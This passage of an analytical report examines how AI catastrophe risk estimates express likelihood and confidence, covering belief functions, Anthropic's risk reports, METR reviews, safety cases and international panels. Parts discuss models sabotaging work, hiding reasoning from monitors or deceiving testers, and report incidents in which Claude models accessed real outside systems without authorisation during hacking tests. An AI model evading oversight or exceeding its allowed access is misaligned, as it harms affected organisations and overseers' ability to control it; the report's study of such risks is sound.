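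For the die, this gives 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12, or about 42%, because it treats each unseen face as equally likely to have a star or a blank. The triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] still gives 25%, since its ignorance is zero. But [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] now gives 49.9%, so the two experts who seemed to agree differ by about 25 percentage points.

A compromise is to use Laplace's rule of succession, which bases the estimate for the unseen faces only partly on the seen ones. After one star in three faces, it gives each unseen face a 2/5 chance of having a star, so the chance of rolling a star is 1/6 + (3/6 × 2/5), or about 37%. One of the rules in *Pignistic Probability Transforms for Mixes of Low- and High-Probability Events* (2015) divides the ignorance in proportion to plausibility, which gives 39% from the same three seen faces.

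The choice matters most when an analyst doubts an expert. Suppose an expert's triplet is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. Lohn multiplies C and N by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn's rule still gives a probability of 20%, however little the analyst trusts the expert, while the equal split raises it to 41%.

Each rule also fails badly in some cases. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against, yet Lohn's rule converts this to a probability of 100%. The equal split depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes, as with the three scenarios for the origin of COVID-19. Listing extinction and permanent loss of control separately would raise catastrophe's share of the ignorance from half to two-thirds. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer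 Theory*, object to equal splits for a related reason. In their example, one of three components has caused a failure, and an expert gives the first a 0.3 chance of being the cause but knows nothing about the other two. An equal split assigns each of those 0.35, which is very precise given that the expert has no information about them.

Lohn's example of the two groups also depends on the rule. Under the equal split, the triplets above give the sceptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50%, so the 250-fold difference shrinks to twofold. The triplets [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group would restore the original probabilities and keep the shared belief of 0.0005. But the sceptics would then be claiming to know 99.9% of what matters, instead of half.

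An analyst can't recover a triplet from a published probability without further information from the expert and a conversion rule. Calculating a probability from a triplet also requires an assumption. Strat (1990) points out in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* that no theory can recommend an action on insufficient information without one. Anyone who publishes a probability calculated from a triplet should also publish the triplet and the rule.

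### Combining two experts

Lohn next considers two invented experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and how the analyst handles contradictions between the experts.

Suppose first that the remainders are pure ignorance, so the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their evidence doesn't conflict. Only the case where both are ignorant fails to support catastrophe, and its mass is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined belief is therefore 1 − 0.68 = 32%, higher than either expert's.

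Now suppose the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the masses gives four cases:

| First expert | Second expert | Mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 | Agreement on catastrophe |
| Catastrophe | None | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | Conflict |
| None | Catastrophe | 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 | Conflict |
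| None | None | 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 | Agreement on none |

The conflict totals 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it, on the assumption that two reliable sources can't contradict each other, and divides the remaining values by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Under Ronald Yager's rule, the conflict is evidence that at least one expert is wrong, but nobody knows which. The rule therefore moves the 0.29 to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

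Belief is similar under the two rules, at 4.2% under Dempster's and 3% under Yager's, but plausibility is 4.2% under Dempster's and 32% under Yager's. This difference is lost in Lohn's conversion, which gives 4.2% under both rules (0.03/0.71 for Yager's). Splitting I equally gives 17.5% for Yager's triplet. The 0.29 also shows that I is not simply a lack of evidence, since it can result from combining the estimates of two experts who each claim no ignorance.

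The two rules differ less when the experts are less sure of themselves. Lohn treats both experts as 30% reliable, which makes their triplets [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] and brings the conflict under 3%. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 7.8% and a plausibility of 58%, and Yager's gives 7.6% and 59%.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The rule treats the experts as independent sources and, when neither admits any ignorance, gives the same answer as Bayes's theorem starting from even odds. Any estimate below 50% therefore counts as evidence against catastrophe, and two such estimates count for more than one. If both experts had instead started at 1% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to the same 15% and 20%, each would have found evidence for catastrophe. Combining that evidence by Bayes's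 theorem would give about 81%.

Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, as many AI forecasters have. In that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for C, N and I and rescales the results to sum to one. It gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7] for the two experts at 30% reliability. Ignorance stays at 70%, whereas Dempster's rule cuts it to 50% because it treats the second expert's opinion as new evidence.

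### Pearl's criticism

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the most thorough case against Dempster-Shafer theory. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief as a "probability of provability", the chance that the evidence is enough to prove a claim. However, people who have to act usually want to know the chance that the claim is true.

In one of Pearl's examples, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin, with heads for ham and tails for turkey. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but the belief assigned to his winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails proves that he has won. If he learned that the sandwich was ham, heads would prove it, so the belief would rise to 50%, as it would if he learned that the sandwich was turkey. Someone who acted on belief might therefore pay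 to find out what was in the sandwich, which someone using consistent probabilities wouldn't do, because the answer can't affect the odds.

Shafer replies that belief functions are meant for cases where nobody can construct a convincing probability, and that the same oddity can arise with sets of probabilities. The first point doesn't help Paul, whose fair coin gives him a good probability. It is more persuasive for AI catastrophe, where no known chance provides one. Lohn also avoids the worst of the problem by reporting belief and plausibility alongside probability, so nobody has to act on belief alone.

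Pearl's second example challenges the triplet's I more directly. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and each has a one-in-three chance. The guard won't tell Art his fate but names Carl as one who will be released. If Art is the condemned man, the guard could have named either Bob or Carl, and Art doesn't know how the guard would choose between them. Depending on how the guard chooses, Art's chance of execution could be anything from zero to one-half. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives exactly one-half for both belief and plausibility, which leaves no ignorance. Pearl concludes that the gap between belief and plausibility doesn't measure how much people don't know.

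Shafer answers that the guard was never going to name Art, so the information is biased, and that Dempster's rule is valid only for independent evidence without such bias. This defends the rule, but analysts still have to check that their evidence meets the condition, and a low value of I in a combined triplet is informative only if they have done so.

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the next sentence, Pearl adds that the methods for combining that evidence can't use this richness. His full remark therefore supports asking experts for triplets more than combining them. Pearl later softened somewhat, writing in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999) that reading belief as a "probability of necessity" had settled his difficulties and made clear where the theory would be useful.

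### Strong conflict, little practice and more guesswork

Dempster's rule can give strange results when sources conflict strongly. In an example by Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor gives 99% to meningitis and 1% to a brain tumour, while another gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.01% and assigns the remaining 99.99% to ignorance.

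A similar problem can arise with two AI experts. If one is certain that there will be no catastrophe and the other is 99% certain that there will, Dempster's rule gives catastrophe a belief of zero. If the first expert instead allows a 1% chance of catastrophe, the rule gives it a belief of 50%. Dubois and Prade had warned in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* (1985) that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results.

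Daniel gives the usual defence, that Dempster's rule is justified only for independent and reliable sources. Two doctors who contradict each other so completely can't both be reliable. If each has even a 1% chance of being unreliable, belief in the tumour falls from 100% to about 1.5%. Other critics still object, and *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* rejects the rule as unable to manage conflict. Lohn accepts that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules whose results vary and are sometimes strange, but argues that people who study AI risk should pay more attention to how they handle conflicting evidence.

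Experts also have much less practice with belief than with probability. Forecasters can check whether events they called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but there is no equally simple check for a belief of 30% and a plausibility of 90%. Lohn concedes that this may make the new numbers less accurate. They may also be more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true. Denœux (2020) describes one way to anchor them, by comparing the evidence with standard examples whose meaning depends on known chances. Shafer could do this with Betty because he had dealt with similar witnesses before, but nobody has a comparable record for people who predict AI catastrophes.

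The triplet is itself a judgment, so it may seem to replace one guess with two. Lohn agrees that policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of the probabilities, but says the main aim is to communicate risk better, not to measure it more accurately. That is a fair defence of rough answers, since an expert who can't tell whether I is 0.6 or 0.8 can still tell readers that it isn't zero, but it does little to justify a value like 0.996 or combined triplets with three decimal places.

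### Imprecise probabilities

A simpler way to express ignorance is to give a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 40%. Theories of imprecise probability explain what such a range means and how to reason with it. In Peter Walley's version, the lower number is the most that someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, here 10 cents. The upper number is the least they would sell it for, here 40 cents. Isaac Levi instead takes a set of probabilities to mean that the person is undecided among them. The nested ranges proposed for the IPCC are also sets of probabilities, each with its own confidence level.

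Mathematically, every belief function corresponds to a set of probabilities, with belief as the lower limit and plausibility as the upper. But not every set of probabilities corresponds to a belief function. Suppose an analyst knows only that each of three rival outcomes has a probability of at most one-half. Each pair of outcomes must then have a probability of at least one-half, so a belief function would need a mass of one-half on each of the three pairs. That totals 1.5, but masses must sum to 1. Shafer also objects to treating belief as a lower limit on some true probability, because in cases like Betty's there may be no such probability.

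Ranges are easier to use in a chain of premises. Lohn combines expert judgments of a single claim and doesn't work through a chain. With ranges, an analyst can multiply the lowest values together, then the highest, provided that each range is conditional on the earlier premises. If the premises in the toy chain are 0.71 to 0.87, exactly 0.5, and 0.01 to 0.5, the combined probability is between about 0.4% and 22%. This method needs no conversion rule, but the range may not settle a decision. The whole range is above the 0.02% risk needed to justify the $10 billion safety rule, but only part of it is above the 2% needed to justify the $1 trillion rule.

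### What the triplet leaves out

A triplet shows how much an expert claims not to know, which a single probability or a survey median doesn't, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is based on measurement. For the toy chain's first premise, that an AI system can defeat its monitors, a specialist who has run no tests but feels sure of the answer might give [0.8, 0.2, 0]. A careful researcher who has run 100 trials, but worries that the laboratory was unrealistic, might give [0.4, 0.1, 0.5]. Both triplets imply 80% by Lohn's rule, even though the one based on measurement assigns more to ignorance.

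One of Lohn's own examples has the same gap. In a 2026 study, AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Experts still don't know how real crises would develop or how far leaders would defer to an AI system's advice. A triplet for the risk of nuclear war could record those doubts as ignorance, but it would not show that part of the argument came from an experiment.

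Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability and to add two questions. The first is how certain they are that the risk will occur, or how strong the evidence for it is. The second is how certain they are that it will not occur, or how strong the evidence against it is. The answers give C and N directly, and subtracting both from one gives I, so nobody has to guess a triplet from a probability. To learn what the answers are based on, a policymaker would also have to ask what anyone had tested.

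## AI developers' risk reports and international assessments

AI companies test their own models more than most outsiders can, so their reports are a natural place to look for the basis of a risk estimate. Anthropic has published several reports on whether its Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), and a report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *Alignment Risk Update* (Anthropic, 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview. The August edition of *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

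| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

None of these ratings is a probability. In the pilot report, Anthropic explained that it didn't understand the possible routes to harm well enough for its staff to agree on a precise probability. An IPCC team in that position would also leave out the probability, but would rate the evidence and agreement instead.

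### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic based its first conclusion on three claims about the model:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Tests, informal use inside the company, and similarity to earlier models |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks | Similarity to earlier models, the first claim, and three pilot tests |
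| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next | An audit of its behaviour, monitoring, and experiments on other models |

Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. It was "reasonably confident" in its overall assessment. It was not highly confident that its three pilot tests had shown the model's full ability, and thought better prompting might noticeably improve the scores. Labelling the claim about sabotage "measured" would mislead readers, because Anthropic says that much of its assurance came from two sources other than these tests.

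The report also lists nine routes to catastrophe. For each, Anthropic states how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's chances of detecting and stopping harmful behaviour, and anything specific to that route. This is close to what the IPCC calls a traceable account. Readers can see, for example, that the evidence gives strong reassurance about plans that need long, reliable execution but less about harm from a single action.

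Anthropic was at least as confident in the conclusion as in the claims behind it. This can be reasonable because an argument for safety may need only one of its claims to be true, whereas in a premise chain such as Carlsmith's, every premise must be true for the catastrophe to happen. A model without dangerous goals may be safe even if it is very capable, and an incapable one may be safe whatever its goals. If each of these two barriers has an 80% chance of holding and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

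This argument is weaker if both barriers can fail for the same reason. For example, a model that was deceiving its testers could spoil the evidence for both. If there is a 5% chance of this, the probability that both fail rises to 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.04), or 8.8%. Anthropic considered this possibility separately for each claim and judged it highly unlikely that deception had distorted the evidence for any of them.

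### The eight claims of August 2026

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage". By August the company had renamed it "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and rebuilt the argument around eight claims. The last column below roughly classifies what each claim depends on.

| Claim | Rating | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities, meaning they can deliberately undermine oversight | Unlikely | Tests |
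| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | Observed behaviour, and judgment about its causes |
| 3. The models have severe, unknown misalignment in a broad range of situations | Very unlikely | Tests and experience with other models |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment in particular situations | Low | Experience and argument |
| 5. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely | Argument |
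| 6. Safeguards would limit catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely | Argument |
| 7. The analysis covers the routes to catastrophe that matter | Sufficient | Staff judgment |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low | Argument about difficulty and motive |

For each type of misalignment, Anthropic treats the risk as the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would then do and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Each estimate is therefore a short chain of premises, mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these steps accounting identities, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the parts. He also discusses Anthropic's definitions of terms such as "pervasive", "severe" and "known", but none of the definitions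 he covers gives a probability range for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

In the summary of the argument that Mowshowitz reproduces, the only statement of confidence is that Anthropic has less confidence in claim 4 than in claim 3. Readers can therefore tell which claim has weaker support, but not whether either has good support.

The missing numbers matter a great deal for Claim 3, which Anthropic supports with four narrower findings. It judges this kind of misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on a review of the actual training, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. From these findings, the company concludes that it is "very unlikely".

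That step could be sound. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each finding alone would move a reader from even odds to the figure for its term. If the findings are independent, their odds multiply and the combined probability is about 2%. If all four rest on the same evidence, it stays near 20%. The findings are certainly not fully independent, because several assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment if it existed, an assumption that depends on claim 1.

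A calculation shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment was 10% before anyone looked, and Anthropic has seen no sign of it. The probability falls to about 1% if the company had a 90% chance of noticing such misalignment, but only to about 5% if it had a 50% chance. Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if claim 1 were false.

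Mowshowitz accepts claims 1 to 3, with reservations, for the models of that time. He rejects claim 6 because he thinks a company is unlikely to have contained a problem that it never detected. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" is admittedly a modest claim. He also rejects claim 7, because Anthropic prepared its defences for eight listed routes, and success against those is little evidence of success against an unexpected one. This is the "ontological" doubt described at the start, about whether an analyst has chosen the right categories, which more testing within the same categories can't remove.

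### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic wrote that its claims implied a very low risk, but that it had chosen "low" because of increased uncertainty from incidents it had begun to disclose in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

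Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A scan that large is evidence about how often such incidents happen. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed the first three cases until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back, which casts doubt on any claim that it would have noticed an incident if one had happened.

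Anthropic therefore changed "very low" to "low" for two reasons. The models had behaved badly in a new way, and the company had less reason to trust its own method of detecting bad behavior. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic again gave the risk as "low rather than very low" and again cited increased uncertainty. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentioned the rising risks but not the uncertainty. This omission is understandable, because Anthropic had used a word for likelihood to express a loss of confidence.

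Separate ratings for likelihood and confidence would have been clearer, for instance "very low if our argument is sound, and we are less sure of the argument than we were in April". Mowshowitz agrees with the final "low" but notes that claim 8 would have required it anyway. If the risk from engineered misalignment alone is low, the total risk, which includes it, can't be very low.

All four limitations that Anthropic lists for this part of the report also point towards higher risk. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often, and some misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find. Under Dethier's rule for the IPCC, an error whose direction is known is a reason to change the likelihood itself, so Anthropic was probably right to change the rating and wrong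 only to use one word for both likelihood and confidence.

### Where METR agreed and disagreed

METR has reviewed several of these reports, mostly agreeing with Anthropic's conclusions but criticising the support for them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. METR's main disagreement, over misaligned reasoning that it called "instinctual", slightly reduced its confidence.

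In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR published this review in March, along with a review of a revised version of the report.

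METR and Anthropic thus gave the same likelihood for partly different reasons. The difference matters because weeks of safe public use can't support the decision to release a model, since they come after it. They are also limited evidence about rare events. A model that caused one visible incident a year on average would have a 93% chance of causing none in any given four weeks.

METR separately reviewed the misalignment argument and the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.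 In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists METR's doubts about the report's methodology among the week's developments.

The section on automated research covers how far AI is speeding up AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based on much more access, including to unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning threshold is useful only if a developer reaches it before the danger becomes large. The possible crossing is the more important finding for planning, and a reader who saw only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss it.

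Readers can't check much of the evidence behind that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore learn that the unseen support is ambiguous, which is more than the intelligence agencies usually disclose.

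### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have organised their safety reporting around capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework has levels called "High" and "Critical", and the company reports in a model's system card whether it is treating the model as having reached either level. In 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

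Google DeepMind compares test results with "critical capability levels" and sets lower alert thresholds to get some warning before a model reaches one. Its reports can therefore distinguish a model that has reached a critical level from one that is close enough to need further examination.

Such results have a clearer basis than Anthropic's overall ratings because they start from tests of what a model can do, but they are narrower in scope. "Treated as High" is a decision about safeguards, which a cautious company may make even when it thinks the model probably hasn't reached the threshold. It doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is or how well supported an estimate of that likelihood would be.

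### Confidence in a safety case

Anthropic's reports resemble safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim of a safety case is usually a plain statement such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and a manager who has to approve the deployment will want to know how confident to be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out for an argument that an AI system can't give attackers dangerous help.

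They used a method called Assurance 2.0. An analyst divides the argument into small components, checks that the logic connecting them is valid, and searches for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a component or the way it supports the next one. The analyst then assigns each component a probability and combines the probabilities in one of two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from one.

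Barrett and colleagues applied both to a fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. If an analyst could justify only 95% confidence in each of the seven, confidence in the main claim would be about 70%.

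These figures are very demanding for statements about how people will use a new technology. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it's hard to quantify confidence credibly, but they think trying to do so improves a safety case because its authors have to look for weaknesses. They also note that the result applies to an argument in which every component is necessary. Two independent arguments for the same claim, each 90% certain to be right, would both fail only 1% of the time.

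#### A Delphi study with language models

One way to estimate the component probabilities is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models in place of the experts. Another analyst could then repeat the procedure and read the reasoning behind each figure, which is seldom possible with a panel of people.

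A procedure can give the same answer each time and still be wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, so several may share a mistake, just as experts who have read the same papers may. The probabilities are also still judgments, and a safety case that used them should label them as such and should not present the method's repeatability as evidence about the AI system.

The search for defeaters seems the more useful part of the proposal. Barrett and colleagues want it to include people from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws. They would prioritize doubts by how likely each is to prove justified, how much it would damage the argument's logic and overall confidence in it, and how much work it would take to resolve. The Dutch diagram for the paint estimate set priorities in a similar way.

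#### The claim's probability and the argument's

Some safety claims include a probability, such as "the chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage is below 1%". Barrett and colleagues keep that probability separate from confidence in the argument for the claim. They compare this confidence to the record of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun.

The comparison doesn't quite work, because if the forecaster says only "sunny", the 95% is the probability of sun. Likelihood and confidence are different when the forecaster says "70% chance of sun". A listener then needs to know whether it has been sunny on about 70% of the days with that forecast, which is evidence about the method.

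Barrett and colleagues also say that a developer can either make a strong claim, such as "no cyber risk", and accept lower confidence in the argument for it, or make a weaker claim and support it better. The nested ranges proposed for the IPCC involve the same trade-off.

### When the argument may be wrong

Barrett and colleagues write that belief in a system's safety depends on both the claim's probability and the confidence in the argument, but they don't give a formula for combining them. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had published a suitable one in 2010, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as an example. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

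P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Its author is 95% sure that it is sound, and thinks the chance would be 0.01 if it were not. The calculation is

(0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595.

The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure in the argument, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the argument fails. Changing one value at a time shows what matters most:

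| Risk if sound | Confidence that it is sound | Risk if not sound | Total risk | Share due to a failed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 84% |
| 0.000001 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0005 | Over 99% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.0051 | 98% |

Making the argument's own estimate 100 times smaller, as in the second row, reduces the total by only about a sixth. Raising confidence in the argument to 99.9% reduces the total by more than four-fifths. A company with a very reassuring safety argument should therefore put more effort into having outsiders look for flaws in the argument than into lowering the estimate it produces.

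An argument that a disaster is unlikely can be unsound and still have a true conclusion, either by luck or because the flaw is harmless. The formula therefore includes a separate risk for the case where the argument fails. This is the hardest number to estimate, because the analyst has to set aside the best available reasons for thinking the risk is small. For AI it will usually be a judgment, and in the last row a tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by almost nine.

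The formula also needs confidence as a number, so a rating such as "medium confidence" can't go into it.

This reasoning is the best defence of Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low". When an argument gives a very small risk, doubts about the argument nearly always raise the overall estimate, because it has little room to fall. But doubts can lower an estimate that starts high. If an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and the chance would be 10% if the argument were unsound, then losing confidence in the argument should lower the estimate.

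### The bodies closest to an IPCC for AI

Governments have two broad scientific assessments of AI that resemble the IPCC's reports. One, the International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises existing research on the abilities and risks of advanced AI. It describes experts as divided over how likely a loss of human control is, but it doesn't give a probability or rate its findings on calibrated scales like the IPCC's.

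According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any particular member of its writing or advisory groups. Such a synthesis can accurately describe the disagreement among experts, but ministers must decide for themselves how much weight each side deserves.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is made up of scientists and experts from all five UN regions. It released its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. According to the UN's page on the report, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, human rights and risk management.

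The UN presents the warning without a likelihood or confidence level. A reader used to the IPCC's rules could take it either as a fact supported by overwhelming evidence or as the panel's considered opinion. The warning also combines a claim that safeguards are inadequate now with a prediction that they will continue to lag. Tests could support the claim about current safeguards fairly directly, but whether the prediction comes true depends on how companies and governments respond.

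The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also says that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. If that is right, ministers will often have to decide on weak evidence, and they need to know when they are doing so. Confidence ratings would let a panel warn them early while still showing which findings are best supported.

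The panel plans further annual reports and shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. The panel's September 2026 brief on loss of control separates what one incident showed from possible future developments, which partly serves the purpose of a confidence scale without special vocabulary.

Anthropic's four incidents show why it is useful to state likelihood and confidence separately. They establish that some Claude models broke into real systems after testers had told them that everything was simulated. They are much weaker evidence that a model would do the same if it knew the systems were real, and even weaker evidence that a future model would resist people who tried to stop it.

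## What the methods share and why AI risk estimates rarely use them

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, environmental modellers and medical reviewers all add something to a finding to tell readers how far they can rely on it. They differ in what they rate and how much they disclose:

| Method | What gets a rating | Who gives it | Likelihood | Confidence | Basis | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
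| IPCC scales | A finding | A team of authors | Yes, if the evidence allows | Yes | Only in the traceable account | Readers change the likelihood when the confidence changes |
| US and British intelligence ratings | A judgment about an event | Analysts | Yes | Yes | Partly: information or assumption | Headlines and politicians drop the confidence |
| NUSAP | Each number in a calculation | Experts | Only if the number is a probability | Yes, as pedigree scores | Yes | Averaging hides a poor proxy |
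| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | Reviewers | No, it gives the size of an effect | Yes | Partly: trial or observational study | Raters disagree, and a guess has no starting level |
| Belief and plausibility | A claim | Each expert | Yes, by a conversion rule | Partly, as ignorance | No | The probability depends on the conversion rule |
| Safety cases under Assurance 2.0 | Each component of an argument | Analysts | Only if the claim contains one | Yes, as a probability | Partly: the argument cites its evidence | Long arguments need near-certainty in every component |

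Only NUSAP scores the basis for a number on a scale whose lowest level is a guess. With the other methods, readers must infer from the surrounding text whether a number came from measurement, a model or someone's judgment.

The older methods also have an organisation or an established community behind them. The IPCC tells its authors which words to use, and US intelligence analysts must follow Directive 203. People who publish AI estimates normally decide for themselves what to disclose.

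### What nine AI decompositions disclose

The nine decompositions below are a convenience sample, because complete decompositions are scarce and nobody keeps a register of AI risk estimates from which to draw a random sample. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. Earlier sections examined four of the nine. Four more come from Touzet and colleagues' survey: Barrett and Baum (2017), Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), Murray (2025) and Righetti (2025). The ninth is the model of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

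The rows for the survey's four papers follow other researchers' descriptions of them, so "not mentioned" there means only that the descriptions are silent.

| Decomposition | Subject | Likelihood | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum (2017) | Routes to a catastrophe from superintelligence | No | Not mentioned | No numbers to explain |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Six premises about power-seeking AI | Yes | In prose, for the total only | In prose: his own judgment |
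| "Dissolving" AI risk | A version of Carlsmith's chain | Yes, as a distribution | No, only the spread of answers | In prose: a survey of 42 people |
| Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) | Seven components of a safety case | No | Yes, as the level each component would need | A proposed method |
| Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) | A general formula for harm from AI | Yes, in bands | Partly: a record of uncertainties | Partly: a record of assumptions |
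| Murray (2025) | One step of a cyberattack | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes: test results and expert estimates |
| Righetti (2025) | Bioterrorism | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes: past studies, expert estimates and forecasts |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Cyberattacks, including ransomware | Yes, as distributions | Partly: the experts' own ranges | Yes: estimates by people and by language models |
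| Anthropic (August 2026) | Eight claims about misaligned models | In words, without ranges | One comparison between two claims | In prose, claim by claim |

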